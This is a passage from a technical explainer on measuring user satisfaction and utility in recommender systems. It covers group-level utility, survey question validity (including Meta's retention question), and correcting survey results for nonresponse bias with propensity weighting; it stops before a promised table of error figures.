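Even with a correct measure of utility, an average can hide what happens to each group. For example, a hypothetical platform shows two items on each visit. The user picks one or leaves, and the log records only whether the user picked something. Leaving is worth 0 and popular items are worth 1. Niche items are worth −1 to almost everyone, but one user in 10,000 values them at 10,000.

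Suppose also that the appeal of each option varies randomly from visit to visit, following the Gumbel distribution that economists often use in models of choice. For a page with items worth v₁ and v₂, the chance that a user picks something and the expected utility of the visit, compared with an empty page, are

engagement = 1 − 1/(1 + e^v₁ + e^v₂)

utility = ln(1 + e^v₁ + e^v₂)

With two popular items on the page, expected utility is ln(1 + 2e) = 1.86. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, expected utility for most users falls to ln(1 + e + 1/e) = 1.41. The table compares the two pages, first for a single visit and then for a platform that learns over 50 visits.

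| Change from always showing two popular items | One visit | 50 visits, with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −10.6% | −0.2% |
| Average utility | +29.3% | +53.2% |
| Utility for the 9,999 in 10,000 | −24.4% | −0.5% |

On a single visit, the whole gain in average utility comes from one person in 10,000, whose enjoyment adds 1.00 to the average, while nearly everyone else loses 0.45. A platform that puts no weight on the future would have to decide whether this gain justifies the loss. The answer depends heavily on how much niche fans enjoy niche items, since average utility would fall if they valued those items at less than about 4,500.

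A patient platform can avoid most of the conflict by showing each user the mixed page until the first visit on which they don't pick the niche item, then switching to two popular items. Most users pick the niche item only 9% of the time, so they see the mixed page for about 1.1 visits on average and lose about 0.5 in total, however long they stay. The fans pick the niche item every time, so they keep getting it.

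An evaluator who looked only at engagement would reject the niche item in both cases, while one who looked only at average utility would accept it in both. Neither would notice that the policy reduces most users' utility by a quarter on a single visit but hardly at all over 50 visits, because seeing this requires calculating utility separately for each group.

The extreme numbers make the effect easy to see, but the assumption that people's choices reveal what they value is more questionable. The platform identifies niche fans by their choice of the niche item. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that people can also click mindlessly, so an algorithm that predicts clicks may identify preferences poorly. More visits won't correct this if people keep clicking on things they regret.

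### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement and stated preferences diverge on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter, now called X, at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

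Participants then saw the roughly 20 tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, how it made them feel and whether it was political. Because both sets came from the same person's account, the researchers could compare the algorithm's choices with a chronological feed. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

Participants liked the algorithm's selection only slightly better than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18. Both differences are statistically significant but not large. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. An evaluator with only the usage data would have concluded that the algorithm was a clear success and missed that users did not want the political tweets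 it picked.

The algorithm's tweets made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations (0.37 for political tweets) and somewhat sadder and more anxious, but also happier by 0.12 standard deviations. A single scale from bad to good therefore doesn't fully capture S here, and the study doesn't show how much weight people put on each emotion. Without those weights we can't calculate the effect on utility, although people's answers about which tweets they want give some idea of its direction.

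The figures also may not apply to all Twitter users. Just over half the participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with a third of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and Democrats were overrepresented. Participants rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The algorithm also had some influence on the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

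Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's selection, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, roughly half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with a larger supply might find civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read.

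## Defining the missing outcome and choosing the question

Sentiment, the running example of S so far, is too vague to measure. Someone who has just watched a video could say whether they enjoyed it, whether it matched their interests, whether on reflection it was worth their time, or whether they intend to come back for more. A log omits all of this, and the answers need not agree. One imaginary viewer might rate three videos like this, from 1 to 5:

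| Video | Enjoyed it | Matches my interests | Worth my time, looking back | Would return for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors shouting over a fence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| How to fix a dripping tap | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Interview with a favorite novelist | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Each column ranks the videos differently. A platform that ranked by enjoyment would show this viewer more videos of shouting neighbors, while one that ranked by considered worth would show more plumbing videos. An evaluator who reports that a new ranker "improved satisfaction" therefore has to say which of these they asked about.

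The definition also needs to say what the recommended option is compared with. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes two rules for systems that suggest outings. One allows a suggestion only if the outing will probably be worth at least the cost of getting there. The other allows it only if the user won't lose much compared with the best alternative. Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 3 to someone after travel costs, and a café around the corner is worth 8. The restaurant passes the first rule, but it is worth 5 less than the café. If the person would otherwise have gone to the café, the recommendation made them worse off, even though they enjoyed the meal and would say so in a survey.

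### From a construct to a question

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists tend to conflate constructs with their operationalizations, while social scientists keep them separate. A *construct* is a quality that cannot be observed directly, such as satisfaction. An *operationalization* is the procedure that turns it into numbers, such as a survey question with a five-point scale. Every operationalization rests on assumptions, and they trace many unfair outcomes to unchecked ones.

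One of their cases is a model for finding American patients who would benefit from extra care, which used the cost of care in place of the need for it. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients with the same needs, and they made up only 18% of the patients the model selected. A job board that used applications in place of satisfaction could make a similar mistake if one group applied more often because its members were more desperate.

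Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing an operationalization for reliability and validity. Reliability means getting similar results when the construct hasn't changed. They describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year. A jump that large more plausibly reflects an unreliable score than a real change in the teacher's effectiveness. Recommender metrics can be unstable too. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) points out that user histories and recommendation lists are often short, so a score can change a lot depending on which items they contain.

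Surveys usually improve reliability by asking several questions about the same construct. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), every scale with several questions had a reliability of at least 0.76, where 1 means that people answer the questions in a set with perfect consistency. The study measured the usability of explanations with only one question, so it could not calculate this kind of reliability there. Platforms can often ask only one question because they can't interrupt people with a questionnaire after every video. POPROX, the research platform in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), takes single questions from longer, tested scales to save its unpaid volunteers time. An evaluator with a single question can still check its reliability by asking some people again a few days later and comparing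 their answers.

When comparing groups, random error matters less than error that differs by group, because only random error shrinks as more people answer. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating sites which found that both men and women overstate their height, but that men do so more often and by more. An estimate of the height gap between men and women based on these profiles would be wrong however many profiles it included. An estimate of a utility gap could be wrong for the same reason if one group tends to give more generous answers, and this problem needs its own statistical tests.

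### Five checks on validity

Validity is whether the numbers measure what the evaluator thinks they measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and distinguish seven aspects, five of which are especially useful here.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Watching a video to the end is a poor measure of enjoyment because it also happens when autoplay is on and the viewer is asleep. Uğurel and Yabe's measure of regret also departs from its construct. They describe regret as a comparison with what the user would have chosen independently, but their formula uses the best of all available activities, so it overstates the regret of anyone who would not have found the best one.

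A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other, already tested measures of the same construct. Recall@N, a standard metric that checks whether the items a person wanted appear among the top N suggestions, has poor convergent validity. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that it fails to capture the utility users get from systems that recommend through dialogue, and proposes metrics that also count the user's effort. But agreement is weak evidence if both measures share a flaw. For example, two satisfaction scores calculated from watch time will agree even when the viewer is asleep.

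A measure also needs *discriminant validity*, which means that it doesn't pick up something other than what it is meant to measure. A satisfaction score on a video app would lack discriminant validity if it mostly tracked the speed of people's internet connections. The study of sustainable choices asked people both how satisfied they were with a choice and how difficult it had been. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer alike, confirmed that each question went with its intended construct.

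A measure that works should also predict related things that did not go into it. Jacobs and Wallach call this *predictive validity*. For example, people who say that job notifications waste their time should be more likely to turn them off. Jacobs and Wallach add that this evidence mainly concerns how useful a measure is, not what it means. A measure can predict something valuable to the platform without measuring the construct it is named after.

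*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on a measurement. In the Twitter study described earlier, Milli and colleagues note that a feed built from stated preferences might reinforce views that users already held. Users' stated preferences may have accurately reflected what they wanted, but whether a platform should rank political news by them is a question about values that better measurement can't answer.

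### Why behavior can't settle the choice

Engineers still have to choose a construct when they can observe what users do, because users may keep watching without getting what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away.

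Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item is worth v to the reflective side on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a chance q that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a chance p that the item draws the impulsive side straight into the next one, whatever the reflective side thinks. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality *moreishness*. A session then consists of the items the user wanted, followed by any that they couldn't resist:

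expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the wanted items, and the second covers the unwanted ones, which bring no benefit and carry a penalty of W each. The table gives the results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| | q | p | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
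| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Content that is harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

Both changes raise the average session from two items to five, so a platform can't distinguish them by session length. One change more than doubles the user's utility, and the other cuts it by three quarters. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, the average session reaches six items at p = 0.8, where utility is zero. Beyond that point, the user's reflective side stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

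Surveys can help distinguish the cases. If people report more satisfaction after longer sessions up to a point and less after that, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. A platform could also ask how much time people wanted to spend and compare it with the time they spent, which would reveal the three unwanted items in the table's last row. But it shouldn't only minimize unwanted time, because that time is also zero for people who never open the app.

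The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones, which is a value judgment. This is reasonable for someone trying to quit a habit, but less obviously so for someone who relaxes with silly videos after a hard day and, when asked the next morning, says they should have been reading. No amount of data on what users watch or how they answer can determine which to believe. Jacobs and Wallach call constructs like this *essentially contested* and recommend that evaluators state which understanding they are using.

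### Faults in what people say

People's answers, like their behavior, are an imperfect record of their considered preferences. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) model both choices and ratings as mixtures of an item's *enrichment*, the value a user gets from consuming it, and its *temptation*, its pull on the user regardless of that value. An item's score is λ times its enrichment plus (1 − λ) times its temptation. Anwar and colleagues assume that λ is higher when people rate items than when they choose them, because rating involves more reflection.

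Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a reality show has 4 and 9. If choices give enrichment a weight λ of 0.25 and temptation the remaining 0.75, the documentary scores 3.5 and the show 7.75, so the user watches the show. If λ is 0.75 for ratings, the documentary is rated higher, by 6.5 to 5.25. But if λ for ratings is 0.5, the show is rated higher, by 6.5 to 5. In this example, the more enriching program gets the higher rating only if λ for ratings is above about 0.64.

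Nobody knows the value of λ for a real survey question. Anwar and colleagues support their assumption with an argument about reflection rather than a measurement. When they apply the model to film ratings from MovieLens, they assume that temptation has no effect on the ratings. That assumption is defensible for a site people visit to rate films, but much less so for a pop-up that interrupts someone in the middle of a feed.

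Even a perfect measure of enrichment would not be enough to rank items well, because people may not choose what would enrich them. One researcher ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix on DVD and sent it back four months later, unwatched. In a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items, when the platform's items were better for people than the alternatives, ranking by clicks gave them more enrichment than ranking by ratings, because they too easily passed up the enriching items that ratings favored and left for something worse. When the alternatives were better, both methods did harm by tempting people to stay. A platform that ranks by considered value therefore also has to estimate whether users will take up a recommendation and what they will do if they don't.

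This limits how the answers can be used, but it doesn't make clicks a good measure of value. Asking is useful in practice because people probably reflect a little more when they answer a question than when they scroll. How much more depends on the question, so its wording deserves as much testing as a new ranking model.

### Meta's question about coming back

Platforms already ask users many different survey questions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from major platforms, lists questions such as whether a post was worth your time, whether it was informative and whether you want to see more like it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using such surveys. These platforms have published little about how they chose the wording.

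*Retentive Relevance*, presented at the ICWSM conference in 2026, is an exception. Bakhshi, Nguyen and six colleagues at Meta wanted a question that would predict whether people come back. Their question was how likely someone is to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They compared it with two existing questions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and "Was this video worth your time?"

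The surveys ran in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, on the video feed of a large, unnamed social media platform. Questions appeared after randomly chosen videos, including skipped ones, next to a thumbnail that viewers could use to replay the video. This is good design because a survey that only followed completed videos would miss most of the bad ones. Bakhshi and colleagues also weighted the answers to correct for differences between respondents and nonrespondents.

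Before the survey, the researchers interviewed eight people in the United States for about half an hour each. They asked what the question meant, which content the person had in mind, how they had decided on an answer and whether the options were easy to use. Seven of the eight consistently told the new question apart from the other two. This is encouraging, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. The researchers checked the other languages by back-translation, in which someone translates the translated version back into the original language to expose errors. This can confirm that the words match, but it can't show how people in the other 17 countries understood them.

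#### Correlations with the other questions

To test convergent validity, Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each person's answers to each question within a category of content, then correlated the averages. The new question had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with matching interests. The averages therefore share about 40% and 34% of their variation (the squared correlations), so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable.

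Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual answers, so these figures don't show how often two questions would agree about a particular video. Some of the overlap may also arise because all three questions appear in the same kind of five-option pop-up, and some people tend to give favorable answers to whatever a platform asks. In the preprint, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave the same correlations with margins of error that did not include them, such as 0.71 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.63. The conference version changes that range to 0.61 to 0.65, which does include the correlation.

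The correlations changed with the type of video. For motivation, learning and do-it-yourself videos, the new question correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For celebrity, technology and fashion videos, it correlated more strongly with interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). Bakhshi and colleagues take this as evidence that the question adapts to different kinds of value. The result does show that the three questions measure different things, but it also suggests that "likely" means something different after a repair video than after a fashion video, which makes it harder for a platform to rank both in one feed.

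They count the answers' low overlap with likes, watch time and other engagement as another advantage. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a strong correlation between answers and later behavior, and treats that as evidence of validity too. Either interpretation can be right. Low overlap could mean that a survey captures something new, or that people are answering at random. But if any result counts in a question's favor, the comparison barely tests the question's validity, so evaluators should decide beforehand which result they expect.

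#### Predicting who returns

The survey answers weren't random, because they helped predict what people did the next day. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether someone would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The model started with 28 days of history, same-day activity, the content of the video and some demographic information. They then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

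| Added to the model | Survey responses | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Matches interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

A five-point gain is large for one answer about one video. On a measure of how well the model ranks people by their chance of returning, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.83 to 0.86 overall and from 0.63 to 0.70 for users with little history. The other two questions produced no significant improvement.

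#### The 14-day experiment

The platform could not survey everyone about every video, so the researchers trained a second model to predict who would give a favorable answer. The ranking system then promoted videos with a predicted chance above 76% and demoted those below 38%. The researchers compared this new ranking with the existing one for 14 days.

| Outcome | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
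| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The effect on sessions is tiny. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time in about 11 months, with a margin of error from once in six months to once in seven years. This can still matter commercially on a platform with enormous numbers of users, but we can infer almost nothing from it about any one person's experience.

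The drop in complaints is better evidence that users benefited, since people rarely report videos they are glad to have seen. But it isn't clear that the choice of survey question caused it. The model that predicted favorable answers also used signs of negative feedback, so it may have demoted videos that attract complaints whichever question it was trained on. A third group, with a ranking based on "worth your time", would have helped to test this. The published results also don't compare the two groups' survey answers, the most direct check on whether people liked the new feed better.

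### What serves retention and what serves the user

Bakhshi and colleagues worked backwards from retention when they wrote their question, then judged all three questions by how well they predicted retention. Unsurprisingly, their question, which asks people whether they will return, predicted it best. This makes the question useful to a platform that wants to forecast visits, but it doesn't make "worth your time" a worse measure of whether videos are worth people's time.

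The results even hint that the two differ. Answers to the question about returning overlap considerably with answers to "worth your time", but adding "worth your time" to the model did not improve its predictions. Most of the predictive power therefore probably comes from something specific to the question about returning. People might anticipate more good videos, or they might return out of habit, since a person who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" after a mediocre video. Their answers might also reflect plans that the logs don't contain, such as a holiday starting tomorrow. The outcome also included returning to watch any videos, not just videos like the one in the question.

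In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, however, a return visit is better evidence of what the user wants than another hour of watching, because the impulsive side can prolong a session but only the reflective side can start one. Still, a return visit shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing. Users would return for either kind of five-item session in the earlier table, although one is worth 10 and the other 1. Platforms can also weaken this evidence with notifications and embedded videos that bring people back without much thought.

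Time may bring retention and value closer together. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the ranking terms that penalize low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month the affected users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks and had recovered and begun to grow by three months. Both results suggest that people eventually drift away from a feed that serves them badly. They also suggest that 14 days is too short to find out, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't establish effects on users' longer-run value. (Whether an early measure can stand in for a late one is a separate problem, with its own methods.)

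On a job board, the conflict doesn't go away with time. The best recommendation leads to a job, after which the user has no reason to come back for years. An honest user would answer "very unlikely" when asked about returning for more postings like that one, and a ranking trained on such answers would demote the postings that lead to jobs. Using retention as the measure would also distort comparisons between groups. If employers discriminate against older applicants, those applicants will search for longer and return more often, which would make the board appear to serve them especially well.

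### Choosing a question

Suppose the job board wants to know whether its recommendations leave people better off, and whether they benefit older and younger users equally. It could choose a question as follows.

1. Write the construct as one sentence that specifies who judges, when, and compared with what. For example: "A week later, the job seeker thinks that seeing this posting helped their search more than spending the same time searching alone."
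2. Decide whether the question is about one posting or the whole service. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom move overall satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect, so questions about single items are better for comparing rankers. They will miss effects that build up, such as discouragement after fifty unsuitable postings.
3. Collect postings on which the possible constructs disagree, such as a glamorous job the user can't get and a dull one they would accept. Write down how a good question should order them, and drop any wording that orders them differently in a pilot.
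4. Interview people from every group and language in the comparison, and ask them to explain the question in their own words. Eight interviews in one group can uncover a confusing phrase but can't show that everyone reads it the same way.
5. Ask some people two candidate questions about the same posting, in random order, and ask others the same question twice a few days apart. Decide beforehand which correlations would count against a question.
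6. Check the answers against something that is good for users even when it costs the platform visits, such as finding a job and still having it three months later.
7. Use the ability to predict return visits only to choose between wordings that have passed the other checks.

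## Asking users and correcting for who answers

Most users ignore a platform's survey questions. The video app Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" in a strip at the bottom of the screen, and users can answer with one tap. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, the question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those appearances get a click, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer.

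Kuaishou can cope with such a low rate because a billion views could still produce tens of thousands of answers. The harder problem is that people who answer may feel differently from people who don't, and sending more surveys doesn't reduce that difference.

### Whom to ask

An evaluator first has to choose between sampling views and sampling people. If one person watches 190 videos a day and another watches 10, an evaluator who samples views at random will ask the first person 19 times as often. The result is an average over views, which may be much higher than the average over people if people who like the service use it more. When comparing groups of users, it usually makes more sense to count each person equally.

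Platforms also limit how often they survey the same person, which affects the sample. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes LinkedIn's rules for email surveys, which allow a member to get at most one survey every 30 days and the same survey at most once every 90 days. Picking eligible members at random each day wouldn't produce a representative sample. Active members are eligible more often, so they would be picked sooner and then be unavailable during the waiting period, leaving too many light users in the pool. LinkedIn instead divides all its members at random into many groups and surveys one group a day in rotation. Each group's waiting period is over by the time its turn comes again.

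Surveys about a particular action have the opposite problem. Suppose a job board surveys 1% of the people who apply for a job each day. Someone who applies on one day of the month has a 1% chance of being asked, while someone who applies on 20 days has an 18% chance. LinkedIn avoids this by considering each member for a survey only the first time they take the action in a month. But most surveys then go out in the first week or so, when a site failure or a big news story could distort the whole month's results.

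### When to ask

Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched at least seven seconds of a video or reached the halfway point, so that the people answering have seen enough to judge. But this rule leaves out the videos that people reject fastest, which are probably among the worst recommendations.

Surveying users only after they watch past a trigger point can also hide a gap in satisfaction between groups. Suppose users are satisfied with 75% of the videos they watch past that point and 10% of the videos they skip before it. Group 0 skips 20% of its videos early and group 1 skips 60%. True satisfaction is 62% in group 0 and 36% in group 1, but a survey with Kuaishou's trigger would yield 75% for both.

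The Meta survey by Bakhshi and colleagues also covered skipped videos, so it could have detected this gap. Its random trigger also has a weakness, because someone who saw only two seconds of a video may have little to say about it. This is more of a problem for judging whether the video was good than for judging whether the platform should have recommended it, since a quick skip often suggests that it shouldn't have.

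Surveys triggered by viewing or clicking miss some experiences. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, note that many readers of their news email only read the headlines. A weekly survey lets these readers say whether they liked the selection, but very few readers filled it in, and the team is considering paying people to do so.

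### Checking answers against clicks

The Kuaishou researchers consider their survey valid because the answers agree with behavior. Users engaged more than their own average with videos they called satisfying, and less with videos they called unsatisfying. But the researchers ran the survey because behavior is a noisy and possibly biased sign of satisfaction.

The check is some evidence that people didn't tap answers at random, because random answers would show no such pattern. But we can't use it to decide whether to believe the survey when the survey and the behavior disagree, which is when a platform needs to know. Such disagreement is common. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with Kuaishou, found many dissatisfied answers about videos that users had watched long enough to count as a click.

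A more useful test would focus on videos that people watched to the end and then called unsatisfying. Researchers could interview those viewers or check whether they later avoided similar videos when they had a free choice. Neither method would cover people who ignored the survey.

### Who answers

*Nonresponse bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Write r for the response rate, μᵣ for the average among people who respond and μₙ for the average that nonrespondents would have given. Duan and colleagues express the bias as

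true average − respondents' average = (1 − r)(μₙ − μᵣ)

In a study of LinkedIn's mobile apps, the response rate was about 0.6%, so the nonresponse bias was 99.4% of the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. Raising the response rate to 10% would reduce the bias only to 90% of that difference, unless the extra respondents also made the two groups more alike.

The study used the net promoter score. People rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the product, and the score is the percentage who choose 9 or 10 minus the percentage who choose 6 or less. In the United States, 0.96% of members actively looking for a job responded, compared with 0.16% of other members. The job seekers' score was 22.1 points higher.

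If the overall rate of 0.6% also holds for the United States, about 55% of the people surveyed were active job seekers, but they gave 88% of the answers. By a rough estimate from these figures, their overrepresentation would raise the score by about 7 points. When Duan and colleagues corrected the American results for job seeking and for how active members were on the site, the score fell by 6.5 points.

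The error can be much larger. Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, studied about 167,000 customer-service chats at Samsung. Only 16.2% of customers rated their chat, and 79.7% of those gave it three stars or more out of five. The researchers trained a model on the rated chats to recognize dissatisfied customers from what both sides wrote and how long they paused. The model predicted that only 45.5% of the customers who left no rating would have given three stars or more. Combining both groups gives about 51%, nearly 29 points below the 79.7% from ratings alone.

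The reliability of this result depends on the model, which makes many mistakes. In tests on rated chats, it correctly flagged 82.5% of dissatisfied customers, and its other published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of the rest. If silent customers had been like the raters, it would have flagged around 33% of them. It flagged 54.5%, so its mistakes on rated chats can't explain the whole difference.

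But the model may make different mistakes on silent customers. A customer who leaves abruptly because the problem is solved might look much like one who leaves in disgust. Three people read 100 of the unrated chats, and their majority verdict agreed only modestly with the model, at 0.296 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. I think the study is good evidence that silent customers were less happy, but weak evidence of how much less.

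Assuming that silence always means dissatisfaction is risky. In the 2020 Google paper *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found higher response rates where satisfaction was higher. But Duan and colleagues warn that after a redesign, people who dislike the change are more likely to respond.

### Counting some answers more than others

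The usual correction is *inverse propensity weighting*, which weights each answer by one over the estimated chance that the user would respond. If one in 100 people like you responds, your answer counts as 100 answers.

Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 users, half of them heavy users and half light users. Among heavy users, 80% are satisfied and 4% answer. Among light users, 40% are satisfied and 1% answer. Overall, 60% of users are satisfied. The platform receives 200 answers from heavy users, of which 160 are favorable, and 50 from light users, of which 20 are favorable. The raw survey result is 180 favorable answers out of 250, or 72%.

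Weighting counts each heavy user's answer 25 times and each light user's answer 100 times. The favorable answers then represent 160 × 25 + 20 × 100 = 6,000 of the 10,000 people, which gives the true figure of 60%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a fifth of the answers now carry half of the total weight. Platforms often limit the largest weights for this reason, a practice called clipping. The last column of the table gives the number of equally weighted answers that would produce an estimate of about the same precision.

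| | Weight, heavy users | Weight, light users | Estimated satisfaction | As precise as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 72% | 250 answers |
| Weights clipped at 50 | 25 | 50 | 67% | 225 answers |
| Full weighting | 25 | 100 | 60% | 160 answers |

Clipping increases precision but brings back some of the bias. Christakopoulou and colleagues replaced the highest and lowest quarters of the weights, so up to half of the answers did not get the weight the theory called for. They chose these limits because they worked well in experiments.

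The platform also has to estimate each person's chance of answering, and errors in these estimates carry over into the result. If it estimated that light users answered 2% of the time, it would give them a weight of 50 and get 67% again. Researchers who use the same method to correct for which items users see or click on also face this problem. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) expresses the bias in terms of the gap between true and estimated chances, and reduces it by blending each individual estimate with an estimate for the whole collection. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists setting these chances as a major challenge.

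LinkedIn used a simpler version, in which Duan and colleagues sorted members into types and weighted each type by its share of the whole membership. They defined the types by the pair of traits, out of more than 20, that changed the score most. In almost every country, that pair was job-seeking status and activity level. A more elaborate regression method gave almost the same correction, 6.4 points instead of 6.5 in the United States and 11.5 instead of 10.9 in Germany. The choice of technique therefore hardly mattered, but since both methods relied mainly on the same two traits, their agreement doesn't show that those traits were sufficient. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much bias was left.

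### When satisfaction itself decides who answers

Weighting worked in the example because satisfied and dissatisfied heavy users were equally likely to answer, and so were satisfied and dissatisfied light users. Statisticians call the missing answers in such cases *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same recorded traits, whether someone answers does not depend on what they would say. The term is confusing because response rates can still differ a lot between people with different traits.

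Now suppose that 60% of users are still satisfied, but satisfied users answer 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 3%, perhaps because they want to complain. Of 10,000 users surveyed, 60 of the 6,000 satisfied users and 120 of the 4,000 dissatisfied users answer, so measured satisfaction is 33%.

Weighting by how much people use the platform barely helps. If 80% of heavy users and 40% of light users are satisfied, as before, then 57% of the heavy users who respond and 18% of the light users who respond are satisfied. Giving the two halves equal weight yields 38%, which is closer to the unweighted 33% than to the true 60%. Adding age, country and device to the weights wouldn't fix this either, unless those traits explained why unhappy people answer more.

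Counting each satisfied answer 100 times and each dissatisfied answer 33⅓ times would give the correct figure of 60%. But to calculate those weights, the platform would have to know how many of the silent users were satisfied, which is what the survey was meant to find out. The platform has only 60 favorable answers, 120 unfavorable answers and 9,820 non-responses. It would have the same records if only 33% of users were satisfied and both satisfied and dissatisfied users responded at a rate of 1.8%.

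Answers like these are *missing not at random*. Ordinary star ratings have the same problem because people tend to choose things they expect to like and then rate what they chose. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study by Marlin and colleagues that showed this by asking users to rate randomly selected items and comparing those ratings with ratings of items the users had picked themselves.

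The same problem can make two equally satisfied groups appear to differ. Suppose 60% of users in each group are satisfied. In group 0, satisfied and dissatisfied users both answer 2% of the time, so the survey correctly estimates satisfaction at 60%. In group 1, satisfied users answer 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 3%, so the survey estimates satisfaction at 33%, creating a false gap of 27 points. A different pattern of nonresponse could hide a real gap.

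The most direct remedy is to get answers from some of the people who stayed silent. A platform could choose 500 of them at random and offer enough money that most reply. In the example with 60 favorable answers, about 60% of these people would say they were satisfied, and the contrast with 33% would reveal a bias that the platform could not detect by showing millions more pop-ups. This is more expensive than adjusting weights, payment may make people rate more generously, and memories fade. A few people will ignore even a paid survey, and for them the platform can report bounds.

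### When the new version changes who answers

Randomized tests have the same problem, because a platform can randomly assign users to the old or new version but can't make them answer. In the Google paper *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019) simulated such a test with users whose satisfaction was the same under both versions.

In the simulation, the new version made satisfied people more willing to answer. The response rate was 15% for the new version and 9% for the old one. A simple comparison of answers favored the new version by 7 percentage points, although that version had improved nothing. Yildiz and colleagues repeated the test 5,000 times, with 10,000 users each time, to see which corrections removed the false gain.

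The candidates included inverse propensity weighting and outcome regression, which predicts from people's traits what everyone would have answered and averages the predictions. A doubly robust method combines the two. Adversarial balancing uses weights chosen to make respondents hard to tell apart from the whole population. The table gives the errors in percentage points, first when the platform knows the traits that affect both satisfaction and whether people answer, and then when it sees only distorted versions of those traits. The average error is what remains when results are averaged over many tests, and the typical error is the median size of the error in a single test.

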